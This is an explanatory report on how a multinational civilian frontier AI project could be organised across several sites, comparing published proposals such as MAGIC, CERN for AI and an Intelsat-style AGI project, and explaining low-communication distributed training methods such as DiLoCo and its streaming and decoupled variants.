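# Running one civilian frontier AI project across several sites and countries

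## What a multi-site civilian AI project is

A multi-site civilian AI project develops advanced AI under one programme and one leadership, with data centres and research offices in more than one country. Several governments, called members, fund the project and take part in it. Each data centre or research office is called a site, and the member on whose territory it stands is its host state. The host state's law applies at the site.

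Abecassis, Barry and colleagues wrote in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that they knew of no direct precedent for such a project at the frontier, meaning at or near the current state of the art. The closest examples they gave come from other fields, such as the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Their interest in the idea starts from the uneven spread of AI computing. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's total, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so a mid-sized country that wants a frontier model of its own probably has to build one with others.

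The word "civilian" describes what the project is for and who directs it. No armed force or defence ministry sets a civilian project's programme, and its staff do not develop weapons or support military operations. The word does not describe the technology, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an adversary's. Some plans for pooling would not meet this definition. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership they propose to strengthen its members' military capabilities, and they consider it a drawback of Meta's Llama models that the licence forbids most military uses. A civilian project would need a similar limit in its own rules.

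### How developers make a frontier model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units loosely inspired by neurons. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A computer sets the weights during training by running examples through the network and adjusting the numbers whenever the output is wrong. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model, and anyone who has a copy can run it and alter it.

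The first stage is pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio to give it broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a 2024 tablet computer several hundred thousand years. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the leading run of 2025 at about $480 million and project $6.6 billion for 2028, though they warn that the underlying estimates are shaky.

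Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little practical use. Developers then refine it, increasingly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code. Each attempt is called a rollout. A program or a person scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make good attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of rollouts, which rarely depend on one another.

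Most of a developer's R&D computing goes to work other than the final training run. Before that run, researchers test data mixtures, network designs and training settings on smaller models, and many of these trials fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing, estimates that research and experiments took up most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, well ahead of final training runs. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, it estimates that final runs took up about 12 per cent of R&D computing in 2025, excluding video models, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 per cent. A project that planned only for its final training run would therefore leave most of its computing unplanned.

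The last stage is using the model, which engineers call inference. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so members gain by sharing the cost. But inference costs rise with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own.

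### What a data centre holds, and why distance matters

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of accelerator chips, with the equipment to power and cool them. The chips sit in racks a little over two metres tall. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers.

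Analysts measure a data centre's computing capacity in "H100 equivalents", with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit. At the end of December 2025, the largest data centre that Epoch AI had observed, an Amazon campus at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, had about 470,000. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, estimates that all of Europe had about 123,000 in operation at nearly the same date, or about a quarter as many. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world.

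Developers put so many accelerators in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which several copies of the model train at once on different shares of the data. After each step, the copies exchange updates so that they match again, which is called synchronisation. In conventional training, no copy can go on until every copy has finished, so one slow or broken chip can delay all the others. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 accelerators, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

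Two properties of a link decide how long synchronisation takes. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Latency is the time a signal needs to cross it. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the orders of magnitude:

| Link | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Between accelerators in one server | hundreds of gigabytes per second | a few microseconds |
| Between servers in one data centre | tens of gigabytes per second | a few microseconds |
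| Over the public internet | hundreds of megabits per second | tens to hundreds of milliseconds |

A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the internet connections in the last row are roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

As a rough calculation, suppose a site training a model with a trillion weights has to send one 16-bit number per weight at every synchronisation. Sending those 16 trillion bits would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet line. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical, much larger run across 23 American sites and allows for 1.8 million synchronisations, about one every five seconds. At 27 minutes each, that many synchronisations would take about 90 years.

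Governments could use much faster connections than a business internet line. The transatlantic cable MAREA can carry 200 terabits per second, so a project with sole use of it could send the same 16 trillion bits in under a tenth of a second. Members can get more bandwidth by laying or leasing more fibre, but this does little to reduce latency, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through each kilometre of glass. Over the 4,800 kilometres of Epoch AI's design, the delay is 24 milliseconds. That is thousands of times the delay inside a cluster, but it is short enough for exchanges that happen once per five-second training step. It is too long for chips that share a single calculation and exchange data many times within a step, so engineers keep those chips in one building.

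### Four things a project can spread

People often treat four separate choices as one when they call a project "distributed". Members must decide where to put the accelerators and which jobs they run, where the researchers work, who controls the weights, and who makes decisions such as what to train, who gets computing time and when to release a model. Control of the weights means the power to copy, run, alter or delete the model, and it need not belong to whoever owns the building that houses the accelerators.

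A project can centralise any of these while dispersing another. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, but one company still held the weights and made the decisions. Avraham and colleagues dispersed computing much further in a public experiment run by their company, Pluralis. They trained a model of 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on some 330 machines, most of them consumer hardware on internet connections. Each contributor's machine held only one section of the model, so no contributor had all the weights. Pluralis still controlled the service that admitted machines to the run and assigned them their places.

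Abecassis and colleagues propose another mixture. They want a few core research facilities, fewer than the number of members, because they think a frontier effort needs a critical mass of talent in one place. They would spread computing more widely, though they expect concentrated machines to perform somewhat better. Appointed leaders would make the decisions, and member governments would oversee them without running the project.

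The choice of training sites constrains the choice of where to keep the weights. Conventionally, every site that trains a copy of the model holds that copy's weights in its machines' memory, so spreading one training run over five countries also puts the weights in five countries unless the project takes special measures. Researchers can move to other countries without spreading the weights, provided they work on the machines remotely and cannot download the model.

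### Reasons for and against spreading

Electricity is the most practical reason to spread a project across several sites. According to the think tank interface, the power capacity of large AI clusters grew from about 13 megawatts in 2019 to an estimated 280–300 megawatts for xAI's Colossus in 2025. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a reported wait of eight to ten years for a grid connection in the United Kingdom. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele point out that a project with several smaller sites can wait in several national queues at once.

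Members also already own or have ordered machines. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 accelerators, and the European Union has planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each. Pooling could let one project use several clusters that are each too small for frontier work, though it would not add any chips.

Fairness also matters, because a data centre brings investment and standing to the country that hosts it, and governments that pay for a project may want some of both at home.

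The last argument for spreading the project across countries is that no single host government could then seize all of it. If every accelerator, researcher and copy of the weights were in one country, that country's government could take over the project or shut the other members out. Abecassis and colleagues make the related point that members with differing interests would find it harder to sustain a blanket refusal to share the finished models.

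Links between sites are slower than those within one, and they add points of failure and engineering work. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power for it. Researchers in different offices and time zones also have fewer chances to work side by side, and a small group may lack the critical mass that Abecassis and colleagues want.

The remaining objection is security, because each additional site is another place where someone could steal the weights or sabotage the work. Even a single large data centre is hard to protect. Epoch AI notes that building one takes thousands of workers from many organisations, and that its cooling equipment is visible from space.

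The feasibility of such a project depends on three things. The first is whether accelerators in different countries can together produce a model as good as one data centre with the same chips could make, in a reasonable time. The second is whether the researchers who design an experiment, the engineers who run it and the leaders who pay for it can work together when they may be in three countries. The third is whether members can trust what happens at sites they do not host.

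Even with better cables, a member that pays for accelerators abroad must trust the host state and the site's operators to use them as agreed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking such promises into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing, meaning the machines a government has reported and opened to checks, is doing the work its operators describe. They must also look for undeclared computing. A project can make the first task easier by designing its own sites for inspection. The second task extends beyond the project's sites to any other computing a member may be running on its own territory.

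## The layouts that have been proposed

The most concentrated of the published plans would put the project at one site, partly so that its members have only one place to inspect. Others would spread the computing, the researchers or both. Many of these plans are called "CERN for AI", but the name specifies very little. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses it for a "single (possibly physically decentralized) civilian AI development effort", which leaves the number of sites open. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants to pool the work because the best safety and security engineers now work for competing organisations, and because a project well ahead of its rivals could slow down. He says he is not sure the plan is the right one.

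### One guarded facility

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but it roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) Governments that signed up would ban all other training runs above a set size, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation. The world's leading experts would work together in one facility. Their work would be compartmentalized, and they would undergo strict background checks and use computers with no internet connection. The paper calls for a politically neutral location and suggests Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

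They chose a central facility because they think testing a finished model comes too late. A model's abilities can improve rapidly during training, so supervisors need to watch each run and be able to stop it. They also feared theft, since a stolen model could do great harm even if its builders had designed it safely.

The MAGIC paper is less firm about the single building than about the monopoly. It concedes that researchers could work remotely, and that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories is possible with some loss of security and control. Remote work fits badly with a facility cut off from the internet, since remote researchers need some connection to the machines. The paper presents MAGIC as one possible scenario among several and does not address whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

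In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also describes frontier training at a single cluster, but with more governments paying for it. The United States, its allies and private companies would run the project as a partnership. The cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard it. Allies would contribute money, talent and their place in the chip supply chain. In return, Washington would notify and consult them, but Belfield doubts that it would give them votes, because it could then be outvoted. An ally that disliked a decision could protest or withdraw.

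Belfield presents this as a scenario to explore and does not claim to settle the debate. He also says that progress in training models across distant sites would weaken the case for it.

### One research hub and a few data centres

The next step away from a single facility is to separate the researchers from the machines. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would give the European Union one research hub and one to five computing campuses, with fast links between them. The campuses would hold 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each with two accelerators. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years. The detailed estimate includes €13 billion for the chips and €4.5 billion for a staff of 3,000.

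They set the limit at five because they expected governments to ask for more. A cluster in each country would be tempting, since every member would like a share of the machines and clean electricity is hard to find in one place. The proposal rejects that layout as a waste of public money, arguing that chips in a large training run must exchange data too quickly for such distances. The plan does not depend on training across campuses, because they estimate that each campus, with 40,000 superchips, could train a model to match those the leading companies were developing in 2024. Training runs have grown since then, so a single campus of that size can no longer be assumed to be enough to match the leading companies.

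Juijn and colleagues argue for a single research hub because they think Europe has too few specialists to divide. They cite a study that found 55 per cent of top AI talent in the United States and the United Kingdom. They grant that a decentralised organisation might hear a wider range of opinions and experiment more. They see no need to put the hub beside the data centres, because those need land and steady power, while researchers want a lively city with good transport. American companies already work this way, with many of their researchers in California and data centres in Arizona.

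The follow-up paper *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a slightly less centralised hub. In-house teams would handle sensitive work and research that depends on quick exchange, while programme directors would have wide freedom to work with universities and companies elsewhere, as at the American research agency ARPA. The founding members would come from the EU, the wider European Economic Area and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

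In a memo for "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with real strength in AI but too little to stay at the frontier alone, Abecassis and colleagues propose a "semi-distributed structure" with a few core facilities that draw on what each member does best. They leave the number and location of these facilities to the founding members. A single facility would presumably be better for reaching critical mass, so local strengths or added political support would have to justify any others.

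Some of the members' data centres would share pre-training, and others would work separately on jobs such as serving users or adapting the model to a special purpose. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to rely as little as possible on foreign-owned computing or computing in non-member countries, because a foreign provider could cut off access or tamper with a model. The plan therefore depends on what members build themselves. The memo counted on five EU gigafactories by 2027. According to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), the number has risen to seven, but the EU opened its call for them only in July 2026, so it seems unlikely that many could be running by the end of 2027.

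### Intelsat, and an Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's plan spreads computing across a group of countries that includes the United States. It takes its structure from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which owned and managed the first global system of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

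The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted the prestige of a network that other countries had helped to create. It led the Soviet Union in this technology, though it trailed in the wider space race. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. COMSAT, a private company created by US law for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members supplied capital and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits, free access to technical information and the right to run their own ground stations.

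Votes depended on how much each member used the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so it needed some European support. If a dispute over certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

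Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. Allies had accepted American dominance because they were promised a new negotiation. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later eroded Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

MacAskill applies this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He keeps the small founding group, the American majority with a higher bar for important decisions, the private contractors and the returns on investment. He also keeps the interim treaty, which members would have to replace within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. One change is that votes would depend on investment instead of use.

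The plan has nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which already share secrets: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world's chip industry depends on their companies. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. A further 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules, and the project would sell the rest in stages.

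With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision by itself, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

MacAskill proposes putting half of the computing in the United States, because the country is more likely to join on those terms and because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand than in the other founding countries. The other half would be in the remaining founding countries, although his draft treaty would allow one of them to host that entire half. This split would not be enough to stop an American takeover, because half of the machines would still be in the United States. MacAskill therefore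 adds off-switches that the leaders of every founding member could use, and encrypted weights divided among the founders.

Intelsat's history supports the voting rules better than it supports the layout. It is evidence that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes accept limits on its control in return for allies. But contractors did the engineering, so the members never had to run one research programme from several countries. MacAskill and Hadshar point out other differences between Intelsat and an AGI project, including AGI's higher stakes and greater military importance, and they do not claim that a joint AGI project is the right approach. In his later note, MacAskill tentatively finds such a project desirable, but he describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

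### Several cities and several host states

*The Moonshot* proposes spreading out the offices as well as the machines. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the essay in June 2026, just after the American government shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He imagines a project started by the EU, Canada and Australia that others could join. A small, powerful leadership would run it like a private company, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the project.

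The offices would be in several cities, partly to suit the researchers and partly so that no single jurisdiction held the whole project. For the data centres, Leicht would combine countries that can build quickly with others that can build on a large scale. He looks for spare electricity in places such as Australia, Finland, France and the Iberian peninsula. He also expects some governments to insist on a domestic data centre in return for funding, which would probably mean more host countries than engineering requires.

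The European Commission's science advisers had already recommended the most dispersed layout. Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024) describes their European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, or EDIRAS, which would give academic researchers computing power, data and training through new and existing centres across Europe. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, argued that this would involve every part of Europe and give all of them easy access. She thought a physical institute in one place was out of date now that people work from home. Another reason, according to a Commission source, was that governments would find it hard to agree on one location for something as sensitive as AI.

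Kimmo Koski, the head of Finland's national computing centre, added that expanding Europe's existing supercomputers would be cheaper and better than starting afresh. He noted that most CERN scientists live elsewhere. But CERN is an awkward example for his argument, because those scientists share an accelerator at one site.

EDIRAS also had an easier task than the other projects because its purpose was to help scientists use AI in their own research. A chemist in Lisbon and a biologist in Helsinki can work on separate machines without any loss, but the work of training one very large model is harder to divide.

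### Hub or network

Well before governments took up the idea of a joint frontier project, European researchers were arguing over whether to concentrate AI research in one place. In early 2020 the European Commission was considering a "lighthouse centre" for AI research, and Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) reported that researchers had split into two camps.

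CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wanted a central institute for up to 800 researchers, with a wider network around it. Holger Hoos, one of its founders, argued that Europe needed a critical mass of the field's best people in one place to compete with companies like Google. Governments might fear that a hub would undercut their own AI programmes, so CLAIRE proposed temporary placements. The institute would employ only support staff, and leading academics would receive large grants and spend part of their time there without moving permanently from their home countries.

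ELLIS, a rival association, preferred a network of laboratories in several countries, like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Its scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, said that the label "AI" now covers so many needs that no single organisation could meet them all.

Diaconu's point holds for AI research in general, but it is a weaker argument against a project with one main product. The visiting professors in CLAIRE's compromise may exchange ideas very well, but a team that builds and repairs a training system over many months probably needs people who stay.

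When EDIRAS appeared in 2024, Hoos objected that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". He also worried that officials could create a distributed institute at almost no cost by renaming existing programmes. The advisers had set no budget, whereas CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics were asking for €100 billion over six years. Grobert replied that EDIRAS would include heavy investment in new infrastructure. Hoos later co-wrote the 2025 Blueprint, which proposes a few core facilities and is closer to his view than to Grobert's.

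The evidence for critical mass is weaker than its supporters' confidence suggests. Juijn and colleagues point to Silicon Valley, where many companies draw on the same pool of experienced staff and investors. One public laboratory in a European city would not automatically have such a pool nearby. Abecassis and colleagues mention Meta, which appears to have struggled despite its abundant computing power, partly because it had too few leading researchers. That suggests a frontier project needs enough leading researchers, but it does not show that they must all work in one place.

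The debate has since turned to RAISE, the Commission's current scheme for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations has asked for a central talent hub in RAISE too. RAISE has also drawn on outside help so far, with companies and foundations pledging models, computing time and other resources to researchers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

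### Objections to a joint laboratory

Some critics doubt that mid-sized countries should build a joint laboratory, whatever its layout. Leicht, who doubts it on financial grounds, estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would pay for some 3 million current-generation accelerators and the data centres to house them. He warns that his computing figures could be well off, though he trusts their order of magnitude. The plan by Juijn and colleagues would cost roughly a fifteenth of his total. The European Future AI Lab, which the French presidency (Élysée) announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), will start with a little over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

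Abecassis and colleagues reply that bridge powers do not need to match American spending in the short term. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier for much less money. They would bet on new methods that depend less on scale, and they argue that even a partnership that fell short would leave its members with skilled people, good data and useful infrastructure. But they accept that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

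Leicht disputes most of this. He argues that the low prices quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. He thinks new methods are unlikely to succeed, and that a richer company would probably find them first. He also sees little value in a model a few months behind the frontier. If the United States restricts its best models, a second-best model will not protect anyone, and if it does not, other countries can buy access to the best.

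Leicht is probably right about costs, and Epoch AI's estimates of how developers divide their computing support him. His case against second place is less convincing, because he considers only a complete lockout and completely open access. A government that lost access for a few months, or only for some uses, would be much better off with a slightly older model of its own than with none. Leicht says readers can take his essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that nobody will ever carry one out.

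The spending objection is weak against MacAskill's project because it would include the United States and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk consider a joint laboratory a distraction, because they think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They want governments to agree on a treaty that forbids the most dangerous AI development, and then to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites. They argue that the laboratory governments are most likely to fund would be one more developer trying to catch up. A merger of all the leading companies during a general pause might make the world safer, but they think it has almost no chance of happening.

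Several of the plans combine a laboratory with restrictions on everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues make a ban on outside training part of MAGIC and say an inspection body could work alongside it. Belfield pairs his partnership with an international agency that would monitor compliance. MacAskill's draft treaty would require members to get approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. His plan also gives other countries a reason to accept the limits, because those that comply would receive part of the project's profits and access to some of its models.

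The European plans have no comparable answer. They are meant to make AI more trustworthy, but also to give Europe industry and independence, and a new European developer would not slow down an American or Chinese one. Even so, a laboratory and a treaty need not compete for long. Members of a multi-site project would have to learn how to check one another's data centres, and treaty inspectors would need many of the same methods.

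The table lists the layouts from the most concentrated to the most dispersed.

| Plan | Computing | Researchers | Main reason for the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One isolated facility in a neutral country | At the facility, or possibly in fewer than ten laboratories | Constant supervision and security |
| US-led allied partnership | One cluster in the United States | Not specified | Security and American control |
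| CERN for AI | One to five campuses in Europe | One hub | Fast links between chips; scarce talent |
| Bridge-power partnership | Members' own data centres | A few core facilities, fewer than the members | Critical mass with shared resources |
| Intelsat for AGI | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | With the contractor companies | American participation with some limits on American power |
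| Leicht's middle-power project | Several host states | Several cities | Faster building; less exposure to one government |
| EDIRAS | New and existing centres across Europe | Across Europe | Easy access and wide political support |

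## Training one model in several distant data centres

Several of these layouts work only if accelerators in different countries can train one model together. This is difficult mainly in pre-training, since reinforcement-learning rollouts rarely depend on one another. How much a slow link hurts pre-training depends on how engineers divide the work.

### Three ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers, around a hundred in the largest models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results to the next. During training, a forward pass sends text up through the layers, and a backward pass then sends corrections down through them. A frontier model is far too big for one accelerator, so developers spread it over many, usually by combining several methods.

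| Method | What each group of accelerators holds | What the groups exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A complete copy of the model and its own share of the text | Proposed changes to the weights | Once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results of one calculation | Several times per layer in every pass |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Results going up and corrections coming down | Once per pass at each boundary |

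Developers match these methods to the links they have. As Avraham and colleagues explain, tensor parallelism normally stays inside a single server, where the links are fastest. DeepSeek trained its V3 model without tensor parallelism, partly because its servers had weaker internal links.

Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several accelerators, is too slow over long distances. The accelerators exchange results about four times per layer in one forward and backward pass combined. Over 5,000 kilometres of cable, each exchange takes at least 25 milliseconds. In a model with 100 layers, these delays would add 10 seconds to each forward and backward pass, and one training step usually includes many such pairs of passes.

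Pipeline parallelism works better over slow links, because data crosses them only where one group's layers end and the next group's begin. Each small portion of text still requires sending hundreds of megabits. Avraham and colleagues made pipelines work over internet connections by confining this data to a much smaller set of numbers, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold. However, a pipeline needs all of its sections, so if each of five countries held a fifth of the layers, an outage in one would stop the other four unless another site kept a spare copy of the missing section.

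Data parallelism is the method best suited to distant sites, because they only have to exchange changes to the weights. Each site can still use the other methods inside its own buildings. Most research on distant training therefore starts from data parallelism and tries to make the exchanges between sites smaller or less frequent.

### What synchronous training demands of a link

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites synchronise after every step. Each site runs its share of the text through its own copy of the model and computes a gradient, which contains one number for every weight. The number shows which way to change that weight, and how strongly, to reduce the model's errors. The sites then average their gradients and all apply the same change, so their copies stay identical.

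Suppose five sites train a model of one trillion weights this way, and each number in the gradient takes 2 bytes. Each site then has 2 terabytes of gradients to share at every step. Engineers often arrange the exchange as a ring, with each site sending data only to the next. Each site cuts its gradients into five pieces of 0.4 terabytes. Over four rounds, the sites pass pieces along the ring and add their own numbers to whatever arrives, until each site holds one piece of the final total. Over four more rounds, they pass the finished pieces along the ring until every site has all five.

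Each site has then sent eight pieces, or 3.2 terabytes. With n sites, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients, which is less than twice their size however many sites join.

If a step takes 20 seconds, each site must send about 1.3 terabits per second continuously. The transatlantic cable MAREA could carry that, so governments with enough dedicated fibre could in principle train synchronously across an ocean. But that rate is about 130 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit business line. If the sites exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the average falls to about 13 gigabits per second. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts this to about 3 gigabits per second.

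Distance also adds delay. If neighbouring sites on the ring are 5,000 kilometres apart, the eight rounds add at least 0.2 seconds to each exchange. That is only 1 per cent of a 20-second step, so for data parallelism the amount of data is a much bigger obstacle than the distance.

### DiLoCo

The best-known way to make exchanges rare is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted it from federated learning, which lets many phones train a shared model without handing over their data.

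Let θ stand for the shared weights, k for the number of sites and H for the number of training steps between exchanges. One round works like this:

1. Every site copies the shared weights θ and trains alone on its own data for H steps. Site i ends the round with its own weights, θᵢ.
2. Each site works out how far it has moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
3. The sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
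4. The average goes into a running total of past differences, v ← μv + Δ. The shared weights then change by θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv).

The running total v, called momentum, speeds up changes that keep the same direction from round to round and damps those that keep reversing. The number μ sets how much of the previous total to keep, and η sets the size of the step. Douillard and colleagues used 0.9 for μ and 0.7 for η. With μ at 0 and η at 1, the last formula averages the sites' weights, which gave clearly worse results in their tests.

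Researchers tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights, using eight workers that each stood in for a separate site. The workers exchanged data every 500 steps, so they communicated 500 times less than in synchronous training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same data and computing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has left when it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

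The comparison slightly favours DiLoCo. The synchronous run used batches eight times the normal size to keep eight workers busy, which saves time but means the model learns less from the same data. When Douillard and colleagues trained on the same amount of data in normal-sized batches, which took eight times as long, perplexity fell to 14.72.

Giving each worker text on different subjects barely changed the model's final quality. This could help members whose laws require certain data to stay in the country, since a site can train on its own data and send out only changes to the weights. The protection is incomplete because a trained model can memorise some of its training data.

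### Avoiding the burst of traffic

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak. In the five-site example, all 3.2 terabytes must be sent at once after every 100 steps. Over a 13-gigabit-per-second link, this would take about 2,000 seconds, as long as the 100 steps themselves, so the accelerators would be idle half the time. Keeping them busy 95 per cent of the time would require a link of around 240 gigabits per second.

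A simulation in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar result. It modelled a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and 20-second steps. Synchronous training needed a bandwidth of 687 gigabits per second to keep the accelerators busy 95 per cent of the time. DiLoCo needed 72 gigabits per second when sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 28 when they did so every 300 steps.

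In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) eliminated the burst of communication by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanging one fragment at a time on a staggered schedule. Each worker kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged the result into its copy of the model when the fragment arrived. They also rounded the differences to 4 bits per number before sending them, though the workers added them up at full precision.

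In their main comparison, two workers trained a model of one billion weights on 250 billion tokens, exchanging each fragment every 100 steps. The synchronous version sent 4,418 terabytes between the workers and the streaming version 11, which is 400 times less. Both finished with a loss of 2.45. (Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and perplexity is another way of expressing it.)

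In smaller tests, a fragment could arrive up to ten steps late and raise the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. Douillard and colleagues recommend a limit of five steps, because allowing longer delays brings little further gain in speed. With 20-second steps, a fragment can then arrive up to 100 seconds late. That is about 500 times as long as light in fibre would need to circle the Earth, so latency is no longer a serious constraint for this kind of training.

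In simulations, streaming needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep accelerators busy 95 per cent of the time, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion weights. Synchronous training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. The streaming figure hardly grows with model size because the computing time per step rises faster than the amount of data to exchange.

These bandwidth figures come from a simplified model that ignores traffic inside each data centre. The quality results are more reliable because the researchers actually trained the models, and a slow connection does not change the results of the calculations used in training.

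The parts of the streaming method seem to depend on one another. In tests for *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), researchers let updates arrive five steps late but exchanged the whole model at once. Training a 1.5-billion-weight model broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the streaming paper's own settings. The researchers concluded that sending the model in fragments is crucial for stable training when updates arrive late.

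### Letting sites run at their own pace

Streaming still makes every site keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) removes that requirement. Each worker trains continuously and reports its progress to a synchroniser, a program that keeps the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser collects it from whichever workers are ready, averages the versions and sends the result back. It can proceed with a single worker, but it waits briefly for others if time allows. Workers that have processed more text count for more in the average.

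The team trained a model of 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens with eight workers. They used thousands of chips but simulated the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million. Each chip in the simulated cluster fails once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. The decoupled system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful training, compared with 58 per cent for a synchronous system that could drop broken chips and carry on.

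The decoupled run used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of the synchronous run, and the two models performed about equally well. The decoupled model averaged 69.8 on text tests and the synchronous one 69.7. On image tests, the synchronous model was slightly ahead, with 59.4 against 58.6.

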